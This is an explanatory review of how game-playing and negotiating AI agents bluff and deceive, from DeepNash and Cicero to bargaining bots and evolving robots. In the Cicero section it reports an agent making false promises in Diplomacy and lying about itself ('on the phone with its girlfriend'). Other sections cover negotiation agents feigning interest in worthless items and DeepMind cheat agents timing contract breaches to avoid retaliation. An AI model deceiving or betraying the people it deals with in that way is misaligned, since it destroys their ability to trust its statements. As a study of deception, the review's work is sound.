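A small worst-case loss limits how wrong a bluffing rate can be. In the example with equal numbers of winners and losers and a pot-sized bet, a player who bets 60 per cent of her losing hands instead of 50 per cent loses a twentieth of a pot per hand to an opponent who always calls. If she bets only 40 per cent of them, she loses the same amount to an opponent who always folds. But a situation that comes up once in ten thousand hands adds almost nothing to the total loss, so a program can bluff far too much or too little there and still be close to equilibrium overall. Several bluffing rates can also be equally correct, as in Kuhn's game.

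The inference is weakest for Pluribus. With more than two players, an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees that a player won't lose, and the method Pluribus used may not reach an equilibrium. Professionals tend to consider it a mistake to open a round of betting after only calling in the previous round, but Pluribus did this far more often than they do.

### DeepNash and its bluffs in Stratego

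In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, including a flag, bombs and soldiers of different ranks, and tries to capture the other's flag. Players can see where the opponent's pieces are but learn a piece's rank only when it fights. The highest piece, the 10, beats every other soldier but loses to the weak Spy if the Spy attacks it. A player can arrange the pieces in about 10<sup>66</sup> ways, whereas there are only about a thousand possible two-card poker hands. Methods that track every hand a poker opponent might have are therefore impractical in Stratego.

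Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, trained DeepMind's agent DeepNash without such tracking or looking ahead. DeepNash learned through self-play, with the pull described earlier towards a moving reference strategy. If the agent chooses an action *a* with probability π(*a*) and the reference strategy chooses it with probability ρ(*a*), the program subtracts η ln(π(*a*)/ρ(*a*)) from the agent's reward. It also adds the corresponding amount for the opponent's action. The number η sets the strength of the pull.

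Perolat and colleagues demonstrate the procedure on matching pennies, a game in which one player hides in one of two places and the other chooses where to search. With η = 0.2 and a reference strategy that picks left 99.9 per cent of the time, the seeker settles on searching left 89.6 per cent of the time and the hider on hiding there 26.3 per cent of the time. By the same formula, a second round that uses these strategies as the new references changes the figures to about 47 and 39 per cent respectively, and a third brings both within three points of the equilibrium, one half. At full scale, a neural network replaces these two numbers. The researchers also removed very unlikely moves from the strategy because many of them were mistakes.

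In April 2022 DeepNash played 50 ranked games against strong players on the online platform Gravon and won 42, which put it third in the all-time ranking. It also won at least 97 per cent of its games against eight Stratego programs. Google DeepMind (2022) attributes these results to its playing close to equilibrium, which makes it very hard to exploit.

Perolat and colleagues document three bluffs from the games on Gravon. In one, DeepNash chased an opponent's 8 with a Scout, one of the weakest pieces, as though it were the 10. The opponent led the Scout towards his Spy, attacked with the Spy, and lost it. In another, DeepNash moved a Scout close to the opponent's 10 as if it were the Spy. This kept the opponent's 5 from capturing the Scout and revealing what it was, and let DeepNash capture the 5 with a 7 a few moves later.

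In the third deception, DeepNash instead made a strong piece look weak. It moved its 10 about, and the opponent, taking it for a weak piece pretending to be strong, attacked with an 8 and lost it. The researchers call this negative bluffing. It can work only if ordinary bluffs are common enough for an opponent to suspect one, just as a poker player's good hands get calls because she sometimes bets bad ones.

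DeepNash also concealed information without giving false signals. In one position it could have captured a 6 with its 9, but it gave that move zero probability, probably because the capture would have revealed the 9. In another it had lost a 7 and an 8, but the opponent had identified none of its remaining pieces, while the opponent's strongest pieces were known. DeepNash estimated its chance of winning at about 70 per cent, and it won. It also varied its starting arrangements and occasionally left its flag without bombs around it. Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion who worked on the project, considers this sound because it keeps opponents guessing.

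Perolat and colleagues give examples of these bluffs but do not count them. There is no simple formula to compare a count with, because Stratego has no equivalent of *P* and *B*, and the gain from a successful bluff depends on the whole position. They describe the training as converging approximately to an equilibrium, but note that calculating how much a perfect opponent would win against DeepNash is not feasible. The evidence that DeepNash bluffs at the right rate therefore consists of its results against people and programs, which is less evidence than DeepStack's designers had.

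### Ataraxos

A newer agent, Ataraxos, is considerably stronger. *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) reports that it plays well above the best human level and cost a few thousand dollars to train. In July 2025 (the date given in Clubic's *Après les échecs et le Go, l'IA fait tomber Stratego*), it played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, winning 15, drawing four and losing one. Infobae's *Una IA le ganó al mejor jugador de Stratego de la historia* (2026) reports that it also won 39 games and lost two against leading players at the world championship, and that the researchers had pushed it during training to keep varying its arrangements and moves.

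Ataraxos learned by playing against itself, as DeepNash did, but adds a separate network that estimates the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move, it generates several likely arrangements of those pieces and tests its options against them. If the opponent has long treated a piece as valuable, the estimate shifts towards a high rank, although the network can also learn that such behaviour is sometimes a bluff.

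According to Spider's Web's *AI nauczyła się blefować. Najlepsi ludzie nie dali jej rady* (2026), researchers found that Ataraxos uses some popular bluffs less often than human players do, but takes risks that experienced players avoid. This is the closest thing to a measured bluffing rate for a Stratego agent, though it is only a comparison with humans. People may bluff too much in those situations, or the bluffs may be popular because they work on people, who may back away from a threatening piece more often than an equilibrium player would. In that case, both rates could be sensible against the opponents each kind of player faces.

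### Why a fixed equilibrium strategy ends the race

Unlike AlphaStar's opponents, Niemeijer could look for weaknesses over a whole series of games. According to the Ataraxos project's archive of the games, the agent played a fixed strategy, and he knew it would not adapt. Vincent de Boer considered this a large handicap for the agent. The series lasted three weeks, as Infobae reports, and Niemeijer still won only one game.

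An exact equilibrium strategy in a two-player zero-sum game has no weaknesses of this kind. In the one-bet game with equal numbers of winners and losers and a pot-sized bet, the equilibrium bettor averages three quarters of a pot whether the caller always calls, always folds or does anything in between. Even a caller who knew the bettor's entire strategy could not reduce that average, and the bettor would not adapt to the caller, so there is no room for an arms race between them. Any arms race took place during training, between versions of the same agent.

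The bettor gives up some profit for this safety. She would average a full pot by never bluffing against someone who always calls, or by betting every hand against someone who always folds. That is a third more than the equilibrium player earns, but opponents can exploit either strategy in turn, and then the race can start again. Natural selection favours whatever does best against the present population, so it would favour the adaptive bettor as long as callers made such mistakes.

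Real agents only approximate an equilibrium, so their opponents can look for weaknesses. The professionals who played Libratus compared notes in the evenings and looked for bet sizes that it handled badly. Each night, Libratus took the sizes they had used most often that were missing from its original plan and computed better replies to them. This arms race lasted 20 days. Libratus used the professionals' bets to find where its own strategy was furthest from equilibrium, rather than to exploit their habits, so each repair left them with less to exploit.

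## Do signals stay informative when sender and receiver compete?

A bet in poker can carry information between opponents because the player who makes it puts chips at risk. Cheap talk puts nothing at risk, so the receiver has to consider what the sender would gain from being believed, which depends on how far their interests overlap.

### How conflict makes messages vague

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gave economists their standard model of cheap talk. A sender who knows something the receiver does not sends a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. Crawford and Sobel showed that in equilibrium the sender in effect divides the possible facts into ranges and reports only which range the truth falls in.

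Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give a version with simple payoffs. A number θ represents the fact, and the receiver chooses an action *a*, which he wants to equal θ. The sender wants it to equal θ + *b*. The receiver's payoff is −(θ − *a*)² and the sender's is −(θ + *b* − *a*)², so the bias *b* measures how much their interests conflict.

Suppose θ is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and *b* is 0.1. If the receiver believed exact reports, the sender would add 0.1 to every one, so exact reports can't be credible. The sender can still be credible if she says only "low" or "high", with the dividing line at 0.3. The receiver responds with the middle of each range, 0.15 or 0.65. A sender whose number is exactly 0.3 would like an action of 0.4, which is halfway between the two responses, so she is indifferent. With any lower number she prefers to say "low", and with any higher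 number "high", so she never gains by lying.

With two messages, the dividing line is at 1/2 − 2*b*, so the "low" range disappears once *b* reaches 1/4. In general, an equilibrium with *N* different messages exists only if 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1. The last column of the table shows how much the most informative equilibrium reduces the receiver's average squared error, compared with no message.

| Bias *b* | Most messages possible | Reduction in the receiver's error |
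|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 96% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 81% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 63% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | None |

Reports that go against the sender's interest are more precise. The sender always wants a higher action than the receiver does. When *b* = 0.1, her "low" report covers a range of 0.3, while her "high" report covers a range of 0.7.

Cheap-talk theory predicts partial honesty when the interests of sender and receiver partly overlap. In equilibrium, the sender's messages are vague but never false, and the receiver interprets them correctly. This differs from the stable bluffing of poker players, who mix true signals with false ones.

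A babbling equilibrium is always possible too. *Signaling Games* (2007) defines it as one in which the sender's message doesn't depend on what she knows and the receiver's action doesn't depend on the message. Neither gains by changing alone, because the receiver would ignore an informative message and the sender's current messages contain no information to act on. Even learners with common interests can get stuck in this equilibrium. When interests are completely opposed, as in a zero-sum game, every equilibrium gives the players the same payoffs as babbling, because any message that helped the receiver would hurt the sender, and she would send a different one.

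### Robots that could light up near food

Biologists expect honest signals mainly among relatives, whose interests overlap because they share genes. *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots* (Floreano, Mitri and colleagues, 2007) tested this with simulated robots that searched for food in an arena 3 metres square, which also contained a poison source. Food and poison both gave off red light, and a robot could tell them apart only at very close range. It gained a point for every moment at the food and lost one for every moment at the poison.

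Each robot could also emit, without penalty, a blue light that the others could see from anywhere in the arena. A light at the food could help others find it, but only eight of a colony's ten robots could fit around the food at once, and they sometimes pushed one another away. Attracting others to the food therefore reduced a robot's own chance of eating.

A small neural network with 30 connections controlled each robot, and the robot's genes set the strength of the connections. Colonies consisted of either ten identical robots or ten unrelated ones, and selection picked either the best 20 per cent of individuals or all members of the best 20 per cent of colonies. The researchers ran each of the four combinations 20 times, with 100 colonies and 500 generations per run, and compared the results with runs in which the blue lights did not work.

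| Robots in a colony | Selection among | What evolved | Effect of working lights on foraging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | Colonies | Light at the food (12 runs) or at the poison (8 runs) | Better |
| Identical | Individuals | Light at the food or at the poison | Better |
| Unrelated | Colonies | Light at the food or at the poison | Better |
| Unrelated | Individuals | Light away from the food | Worse |

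Among identical robots under colony selection, blue light marked food in 12 runs and poison in eight. Robots approached the light in all 12 food runs and avoided it in seven of the eight poison runs. Marking food worked better, with an average score of 260 against 197 for marking poison. Yet no run switched codes in the last 200 generations, because changing only the signal or only the response would have destroyed communication.

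Robots with weaker common interests signalled less consistently. In the first combination, robots that used light to warn of poison did so 82 per cent of the time when they detected it, compared with only 18 and 24 per cent in the two mixed combinations. The less consistent warnings were also easier to abandon, and in four runs the robots switched to marking food instead.

Only unrelated robots under individual selection evolved misleading signals. In all 20 runs, they tended to emit light when far from food, and in 17 of those runs robots were still attracted to it. Floreano and colleagues suggest that the robots emitted light at random at first and came to approach it because the food, where they gathered, was the brightest place in the arena. Emitting light elsewhere could then draw competitors away. The attraction weakened over the last 200 generations, so the receivers were still adapting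 when the experiment ended.

### Why some information survived

Mitri, Floreano and Keller examined this last combination more closely in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests* (2009). They again used 100 groups of ten unrelated robots, let the best 20 per cent of individuals reproduce, and followed 20 separate lines for 500 generations.

In a control experiment, the robots had no influence over their lights, which came on at random half the time. The light still indicated where the food was, because robots that found food stayed there. In every generation after the second, the light was significantly stronger near food than elsewhere, and after generation 9, robots were significantly attracted to it. Biologists call such information a cue, because it is a by-product of behaviour that serves another purpose.

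In the main experiment the robots' genes also controlled the light. Mitri and colleagues measured how much information the light carried with an index that is 0 if blue light comes equally from all directions relative to the food, and 1 if it always comes from a predictable direction. At first the robots emitted light at random, as in the control. As they became better at finding food, the index rose, peaking at 0.12 in generation 16.

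By then, a robot that lit up at the food attracted competitors. Robots that stayed dark there did better and had more offspring, and the index fell steeply until generation 46. After generation 22 the light was always significantly less informative than in the control. After generation 52 robots were much less likely to emit light near food than near poison.

But the information never disappeared. On average, robots remained attracted to blue light until the end, with an attraction of 0.06 after generation 36, compared with about 0.2 in the control. In the last ten generations, 61.5 per cent of robots never emitted light near food, while 11.2 per cent did so more than half the time. Their responses to blue light varied just as widely, with about a third avoiding it and slightly more than a third over twice as attracted to it as the average robot.

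Mitri and colleagues attribute this to feedback between senders and receivers. When light reliably indicates food, robots follow it closely, so a robot that lights up while feeding soon attracts others. As more robots conceal the food, light becomes less reliable and others pay less attention to it. Lighting up then does a robot less harm, so selection against it weakens. They found that attraction to light declined between generations 36 and 200, and that selection against light near food was weaker when attraction was lower. However, the correlation was small, averaging 0.13, and was significant in only 11 of the 20 lines.

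A rough calculation shows how much difference such a feedback could make. Let *f* be the share of robots that light up near food, and let mutation turn dark robots into lit ones at a small rate *m*. If selection removed lit robots at a constant rate *s*, the two processes would balance when *sf* = *m*, so *f* = *m*/*s*. If the removal rate were instead *kf*, because other robots heed the light only as far as it is informative, the balance would come when *kf*² = *m*, so *f* = √(*m*/*k*). With *m* = 0.0001 and *s* = *k* = 0.01, 1% of robots would light up near food in the first case and 10% in the second.

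Mitri and colleagues also tested the role of mutation by cutting its rate a hundredfold after generation 250. By the rough calculation, light near food should eventually have become ten times rarer, but it fell by only a third, from 12 to 8 per cent of the time. Selection acts slowly once it has become very weak, so 250 generations may have been too few to reach the new balance. The information content did not fall significantly. With fewer harmful mutations, more robots found the food, which made up for each robot emitting less light there.

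Honest and cheating animals do equally well in Enquist's threat game, but a robot that lights up at the food does slightly worse than one that stays dark. Robots that light up persist because mutation keeps producing them. Communication can therefore remain partly informative for as long as anyone observes it, even if honesty is not a good strategy for the individual.

The evidence that these robots deceived one another is also less clear than the 2007 report suggests. Floreano and colleagues described light away from food as a deceptive strategy, but two years later Mitri and colleagues described much the same behaviour as suppression of information. A robot that goes dark at the food is concealing it, but light elsewhere is functional deception only if it benefits the robot that emits it. Since all robots started with their lights on half the time, light away from food may have remained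 only because selection removed the light near it. Any benefit from luring competitors away would also go to every other robot at the food, including those that never emit light, so selection for lying would be weak. Mitri and colleagues measured selection on light near food, which can't show whether robots that light up elsewhere do better than robots that stay dark everywhere.

### Bargaining in invented symbols

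The robots' light acquired a meaning without anyone trying to communicate. In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) instead gave reinforcement-learning agents strings of symbols that meant nothing at first. Two agents had to divide peppers, cherries and strawberries, with up to five of each. Each agent knew only its own values for the items. They took turns proposing a division until one accepted the other's latest proposal, and if time ran out, neither received anything.

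In some runs, each agent could see the other's proposals, which were binding because the other agent could accept them. In other runs, the proposals were hidden and the agents could exchange only the symbols, so an agent had to decide whether to accept an offer it knew about only from the other's messages. Selfish agents each earned the value of their own items, while prosocial agents each earned the combined value of both agents' items.

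Selfish agents did not learn to use the symbols. Over 20 runs they earned 75 per cent of the highest possible joint reward, no better than the 77 per cent they earned without communication. Most of their messages repeated a single symbol. A separate network trained to predict the agents' private values from the messages was right 21 per cent of the time for the first agent and 25 per cent for the second, against 20 per cent for guessing. When selfish agents could see each other's proposals as well as the symbols, they earned 87 per cent of the highest possible joint reward.

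Prosocial agents reached 99 per cent with symbols alone and 95 per cent without communication. The second agent described its values and the first listened. The guessing network recovered the second agent's values 81 per cent of the time and the first agent's only 26 per cent.

The selfish agents did not lie to each other, since their symbols never acquired a meaning that could be false. They also did not need to lie to exploit more generous partners. In another experiment, Cao and colleagues trained one agent with a community of ten others, of which one or five were prosocial. A selfish agent that could communicate only through symbols received 97 to 100 per cent of the maximum it could have earned from the prosocial members. Agents used the symbols to convey information in only one community, where the agent under study was itself prosocial.

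Cao and colleagues see the selfish agents' failure to communicate as consistent with Crawford and Sobel's theory, which rules out communication once interests diverge far enough. The bargainers' interests may not have diverged that far, since both lost if they failed to agree, and both could gain by trading items they valued little for items they valued more. They may have been stuck in a babbling equilibrium although a better one existed. The researchers also suspect that the one-off games contributed, since an agent with no memory of past partners can't punish a liar.

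### How much conflict communication survives

*Emergent Communication under Competition* (Noukhovitch et al., 2021) varies the conflict between sender and receiver gradually to find where communication breaks down. In its game, the receiver picks a point on a circle. The sender and receiver each have a preferred point, and only the sender knows where these are. The angle between the two points sets the degree of conflict, from 0° (none) to 180° (complete).

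A receiver with no information ends up, on average, 90° from either agent's preferred point. If the sender reveals everything, a selfish receiver goes to his own preferred point, so her loss is the angle between the two points. Judged by average distance, she does better to be honest than silent when that angle is below 90°, and worse when it is above. The agents roughly matched this pattern, communicating less information as the angle grew and a negligible amount from 120° on. Agents trained with ordinary learning methods and no special reward for honesty therefore still communicated despite considerable conflict of interest.

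A message that changes what the receiver does shows influence, but if only the sender benefits, it is manipulation rather than communication, and the receiver would be better off ignoring it. An experimenter who counts every such response as successful communication would overlook deception. An experimenter can also mistake an informative message for an influential one. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) found agents whose messages revealed what they were about to do but had no effect on the other agent or the environment.

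Noukhovitch and colleagues returned to the bargaining game and failed to reproduce the earlier results with free symbols, so the exact figures of Cao and colleagues deserve some caution. Noukhovitch and colleagues concluded that communication emerges only if both agents benefit from it. After a slight change to the rules, competing bargainers did communicate. The lack of communication in the 2018 study was therefore at least partly due to that particular game, and shouldn't count as a general result about selfish agents.

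### Feigned interest in worthless items

Agents that bargain in English start with a vocabulary their partners already believe. For *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) collected 5,808 written negotiations between people dividing books, hats and balls. Each person had private values for the items, which added up to 10 points. The researchers first trained a neural network to imitate these conversations. They then improved it with reinforcement learning and by having it simulate how a conversation might continue after each of ten possible messages, then send the message with the highest expected score.

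"Deal or No Deal? End-to-End Learning for Negotiation Dialogues" reports "numerous cases" in which its agents showed interest in a worthless item and later gave it up as though making a concession. In the one example it prints, the agent valued the two hats at 5 points each and everything else at nothing. It first asked for the hats and all four books, offering its human partner the ball. When she refused, it asked for just the hats and let her have the books and the ball. She accepted and scored 6, while the agent scored 10. She had not been strictly truthful either, saying the ball would give her nothing when it was worth 2 points to her.

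Nobody taught the agent this trick. People in the training conversations were generally honest, so an agent that only imitated them would seldom deceive, but choosing messages by expected score can favour deception. The agents also learned to begin a message with words of agreement such as "Deal" and then make a counter-offer, which frustrated their human partners. Lewis and colleagues think the network had learned that such words usually come at the end of a successful negotiation.

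Lewis and colleagues do not report how often the agents feigned interest. The agents' private values would make it easy to count how often each one asked for items worth nothing to it. But an agent that always opens by asking for everything would also ask for worthless items, without any strategy of conceding them later. Evidence of feigned interest would require that an agent ask for worthless items more often than the agent trained only to imitate people, and that conceding them later improve its deal.

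The results against people give little reason to think that this hard bargaining helped overall. The agent with both improvements scored 8.3 points to the imitating agent's 4.2 when the two negotiated with each other. Against people it scored 4.6, about the same as the imitating agent's 4.7. It got better terms when it reached a deal with a person, but it did so in only 57 per cent of negotiations, compared with 76 per cent for the imitating agent. People often preferred no deal to giving in to a stubborn opponent. Feigned interest was only one part of this bargaining style, so its separate effect remains unclear.

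The experiment also couldn't show an arms race, because only one agent learned during reinforcement learning. It practised against a fixed copy of the imitating network, since when both sides learned, their messages drifted away from human language. If the partner had learned too, requests might have lost their value as evidence of which items an agent valued, and bluffing about worthless items would then have stopped working.

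### Partial honesty or silence

None of these experiments usually ended in stable deception. When both sides could adapt and a signal already had some meaning, it generally became less informative as conflict increased, but often kept some value. When symbols started without meaning, selfish bargainers mostly failed to give them any. The unrelated robots did produce misleading signals, but their attraction to those signals was fading. The English-speaking agents also deceived their partner, but that partner could not learn from experience.

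Little research has tested this question with learning agents. The review *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) reports that most work on communication between deep-learning agents concerned cooperation, and the survey *Emergent Language* (2024) found only one study of a fully competitive setting. In theory, cheap talk can convey little information in such settings, but most animal signalling takes place where interests only partly conflict.

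Recent work has mostly approached the question through evolutionary models, such as the 2025 model of plants that could warn their neighbours. *Exploration enhances cooperation in the multi-agent communication system* (2026) describes a cheap-talk game in which players can announce that they will cooperate, or stay silent, before deciding whether to help each other. Each of the eight possible strategies specifies whether to announce and how to treat partners who did or did not. One strategy is to lie, by announcing cooperation and never cooperating. Cooperation increases when players explore, which means occasionally trying strategies other than the most successful one so far. Mutation played a similar role among the robots by continually bringing back individuals that lit up near food.

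A more direct test of deception would start with agents that already communicate well because their interests coincide, then increase the conflict in small steps while both sides kept learning. False messages might spread first and destroy the receivers' trust, or senders might become vaguer without saying anything untrue, as Crawford and Sobel's equilibria would suggest. The experiments with robots and bargainers set the degree of conflict at the start, so they can't show which of these changes makes communication fail. Diplomacy comes closer to such a test because its players begin with a shared language and their interests shift as alliances form and break.

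## Did Cicero lie, and how do honest negotiators defend themselves?

In Diplomacy, each of seven players commands the armies and fleets of a European power on the eve of the First World War. A player wins by controlling more than half of the supply centres, which are marked regions of the map. Before every turn the players negotiate in private, two at a time, and then all of them give their orders simultaneously. A unit can support another player's unit in an attack, so players who cooperate can break through where a lone player would get stuck. Promises are not binding, so a player who has promised support can attack instead, and the victim finds out only when everyone sees the orders.

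### How Cicero chose its moves and its words

Meta built an agent called Cicero to play this game with people in ordinary English. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) reports that even in games without conversation, an agent trained only by self-play, against copies of itself, had done badly among several human players because it did not play as human allies expected. The researchers therefore tied Cicero's planning to records of 125,261 human games, about 40,000 of which included conversations.

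On each turn, Cicero first predicted what the other players would do. A network trained to imitate people estimated the probability τ(*a*) that a player would choose the orders *a*, given the board and the conversation so far. A planning algorithm then allowed for self-interest. If *Q*(*a*) is what those orders are worth to the player, the algorithm made its prediction proportional to

τ(*a*) e<sup>*Q*(*a*)/λ</sup>,

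where a large λ keeps the prediction close to human habit and a small λ moves it towards whatever pays best. This is the pull towards a reference strategy that DeepNash also used, except that here the reference is human play.

Cicero chose its own orders by maximising their expected value plus λ ln τ(*a*). Because τ depends on the conversation, orders that fitted what Cicero had said scored higher, but λ was only 0.003. If values run from 0 to 1, orders that the conversation made a hundred times less likely lost 0.003 × ln 100, or about 1.4 percentage points, so Cicero's promises affected its orders only when it had little to gain by breaking them.

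A language model then wrote messages to fit an "intent", a list of moves for Cicero and the player it was addressing. For the current turn, Cicero's moves were the orders it was planning at that moment, and the other player's were whichever of their plausible moves helped Cicero most. Moves for later turns came from a network that imitated people, not from Cicero's own planning.

People often lie in Diplomacy, and a model that learned which words go with which orders would have learned to sound friendly before an attack. To avoid this, the researchers trained another network on situations where an automatic lie detector had found no deception about orders. They used this network to infer the moves that each message implied, so a promise to stay out of Belgium counted as a plan to stay out of Belgium, even if the player then invaded. The language model learned to write from these inferred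 plans.

Several filters checked each draft message. One group of networks looked for nonsense. Another filter removed drafts that contradicted Cicero's plan, and caught 65 per cent of such drafts in a test on about 1,000 messages. A further filter predicted how the other players would respond to a draft, and removed it if it made Cicero's planned orders less valuable. The researchers added this filter because an agent that always talks about its real plans may warn its victims. Cicero recalculated its plan whenever it sent or received a message, and played the latest version at the end of the turn.

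Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league with five-minute negotiation periods. Its opponents did not know they were playing against a program. Cicero averaged a score of 25.8 per cent, compared with 12.4 per cent for its 82 human opponents, and ranked in the top tenth of participants who played more than one game.

### A false promise or a changed plan?

Bakhtin and colleagues described Cicero as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Mike Lewis, a team member who had also worked on the agents that bargained over books and hats, made the stronger claim that Cicero was "designed to never intentionally backstab" (quoted in *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-playing AI*). He added that "sometimes it changes its mind", according to Rock Paper Shotgun's *Meta's new AI can beat human players at Diplomacy*.

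In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) examined transcripts of the games and called Cicero "an expert liar". They count a promise as honest only if the player means it when making it and keeps it afterwards. Some of their examples concern only the second requirement. As France, Cicero agreed with England to keep a zone free of troops, but soon proposed to Germany that they attack England. As Austria, it attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. When the Russian player asked why, it answered that it had expected Russia to betray it.

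Their most serious example concerns the first requirement. Playing France again, Cicero agreed with Germany that Germany would invade the North Sea. It then told England it would help defend the North Sea, and told Germany that England believed this. Park and colleagues call this premeditated because Cicero offered England help only after it had arranged the attack.

Meta's team had already given a general answer in a Reddit question-and-answer session. Posting as MetaAI_Official, it said that Cicero might not follow through on what it had discussed because it might change its mind about its moves, but that it did not intentionally lie to mislead opponents. *We need to talk about Cicero*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, tests this defence on the North Sea case by comparing two people who let down a prospective flatmate. One has secretly signed for another flat and lets the friend keep looking.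 The other signs a lease in good faith and then gets a job in another town. The essay concedes that Cicero could technically have changed its plan, as the second person did, between each message and the next, but it dismisses this reading as absurd and argues that the effect on England is what matters.

The reading is less absurd for Cicero than for a person. Cicero recalculated its plan after every message, and its planner considered how conversation affected moves on the current turn only, so it could not plan a false friendship over several turns. But its design also allowed it to send statements that were already false. People seldom admit to a coming attack, so the language model had few examples of what to write when the plan was hostile. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that such plans sometimes took it outside what it had learned. If it then wrote something reassuring, the filter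 for contradictions might miss it, and the filter for strategic value would tend to keep it while removing a candid warning. Choosing drafts this way could favour useful falsehoods even though no part of the program was designed to select them.

Deciding between these explanations would require knowing what Cicero planned when it wrote to England. Park and colleagues rely on the order of the messages, which makes a changed plan look unlikely but doesn't rule it out. "Premeditated" is therefore stronger than the evidence supports. The case still fits the functional definition, since England received false information that benefited Cicero. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) also classes Cicero as deceptive because of what it led others to accept, and cites the filter that hid hostile plans. However, the filter itself concealed those plans by removing true messages and did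 not write false ones.

One of Cicero's falsehoods was about itself rather than its plans. After a technical failure had kept it offline for ten minutes, a player asked where it had been, and it replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. The researchers had tied its messages to moves on the board, but nothing ensured that its remarks about itself were true.

### How often Cicero and its opponents deceived

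Striking examples don't show how common deception was. In *It Takes Two to Lie* (2020), Peskov, Cheng and colleagues had developed a way to measure it among people. They collected 17,289 messages from Diplomacy games in which senders marked whether each message was truthful and receivers marked whether they believed it. Both labels are necessary because the receiver's label alone can't distinguish a disbelieved lie from a disbelieved truth.

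*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to 24 games, each with two to four people and Cicero in the remaining seats. The players knew that some of their opponents were programs. People marked their own messages as true, false or neutral. Cicero could not label its messages, so the researchers built a program that translated messages into moves and flagged a broken commitment if the sender's final orders did not include the promised move. The table gives each figure as a share of the messages sent from one kind of player to the other.

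| Sender and receiver | Messages | Sender marked as a lie | Receiver suspected a lie | Flagged as broken commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human to human | 2,276 | 2.0% | 7.1% | 1.5% |
| Human to Cicero | 5,151 | 5.3% | Not measured | 1.2% |
| Cicero to human | 6,960 | Not measured | 14.4% | 0.8% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | Not measured | Not measured | 0.6% |

People suspected Cicero of lying twice as often as they suspected one another, although the program flagged its messages about half as often as theirs. Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that humans are more deceptive than Cicero. Cicero was more reliable per message, but it sent about twice as many messages per game as a person did, so an opponent could expect about as many broken commitments from it. The program flagged 1.3 per game for Cicero and 1.4 for each human player.

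The program also made many mistakes. Experts judged only 51 per cent of the messages it flagged to be deceptive, and it found 71 per cent of the messages they considered deceptive. If both percentages were the same for all senders, the corrected rates of deception would be about 0.5 per cent of messages from Cicero to people, 0.9 per cent from people to Cicero and 1.1 per cent from people to other people. The program could not recognise false offers of alliance, because these name no particular move. In one game, a person playing Italy accepted Cicero's offer of an alliance without intending to honour it, and the program did not flag the message.

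The figures also don't distinguish a false promise from a changed plan. Wongkamjan and colleagues count an unannounced change of plan as deceptive because the other player may still rely on the promise. In a sample of 1,611 messages written by people, experts identified 16 as lies, but the senders had marked only three of these. Some of the others came from players who had apparently meant what they wrote and then acted differently. The experts also missed nearly all of the 75 messages that senders had marked as lies. Outside observers therefore have trouble inferring even a human player's intentions from messages and moves, which is a reason for caution about Cicero's intentions too.

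It is also unclear how much Cicero gained from what it said. The researchers ran 180 games between copies of Cicero, in which three of the seven could send messages. Depending on the condition, these copies sent normal English, only information about moves, or random messages from old games. The best condition added 0.2 supply centres compared with random messages, a difference that could easily be chance, while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. Conversation may matter more with people than with copies, but Cicero's strength evidently came mostly from its tactics. Park and colleagues say that repeated deception helped Cicero win the North Sea game by a wide margin, but it would be hard to establish from that one game that the deception helped.

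### Agents that punish broken agreements

A player who can't detect lies in advance can still respond to them afterwards. Everyone in Diplomacy sees the orders at the end of the turn, so a broken promise about a move soon becomes public. Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, used this to study what makes promises credible. Their agents, built at DeepMind, negotiated through formal contracts rather than in English. Each contract limited what two players could do on the next turn.

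One set of rules let two agents agree only not to attack each other, while another let them agree on exact orders for all their units. An agent simulated the next turn many times with and without each possible contract, looking for the one that best balanced the two sides' gains. In game theory, this is usually the contract with the largest product of the two sides' gains over having no deal. When contracts were binding, agents that could make them won up to 2.5 times as often as agents that could not communicate. Under the simpler peace agreements, the advantage was at most 56 per cent.

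The researchers then made the contracts unenforceable and introduced two kinds of cheat. The simpler one signed contracts and then played as if the contracts did not exist. The more sophisticated one assumed that its partner would keep the contract and looked for the best reply, even if that reply broke the contract. This second cheat won two to three times as often as agents that always kept their contracts, because it knew from the contract what its partner was about to do.

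Kramár and colleagues tried two defences. Some agents stopped negotiating with any player that had broken a contract with them, which greatly reduced the cheats' advantage and sometimes eliminated it. Others punished the cheat for the rest of the game. Instead of maximising their own chance of winning, *V*<sub>own</sub>, they maximised

*V*<sub>own</sub> − *V*<sub>cheat</sub>.

A punisher will give up two percentage points of its own chance of winning if this reduces the cheat's chance by more than two. When punishers outnumbered the sophisticated cheats, a cheat won much less often than a punisher.

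These cheats broke contracts for even the smallest gain, which is a poor strategy against opponents that retaliate. The researchers therefore designed a cheat that kept every contract until the immediate gain from a breach exceeded one threshold and its opponents' remaining ability to retaliate fell below another. From then on it behaved like the sophisticated cheat. The researchers tested many pairs of thresholds against six punishers, with more than 40,000 games for each.

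The most successful version kept 99.8 per cent of its contracts under the peace rules and 99.7 per cent under the rules for exact orders. In games where it broke a contract, it first did so late, on average in turn 82 of 101 under the peace rules. It won 1.7 per cent more often than a punisher under the peace rules and 1.0 per cent more often under the rules for exact orders. With seven players, a 1.7 per cent advantage means winning about 14.5 per cent of games instead of 14.3. It won over half of the games in which it broke a contract, but it waited until its opponents were weak, so that figure doesn't show how much breaking the contract helped.

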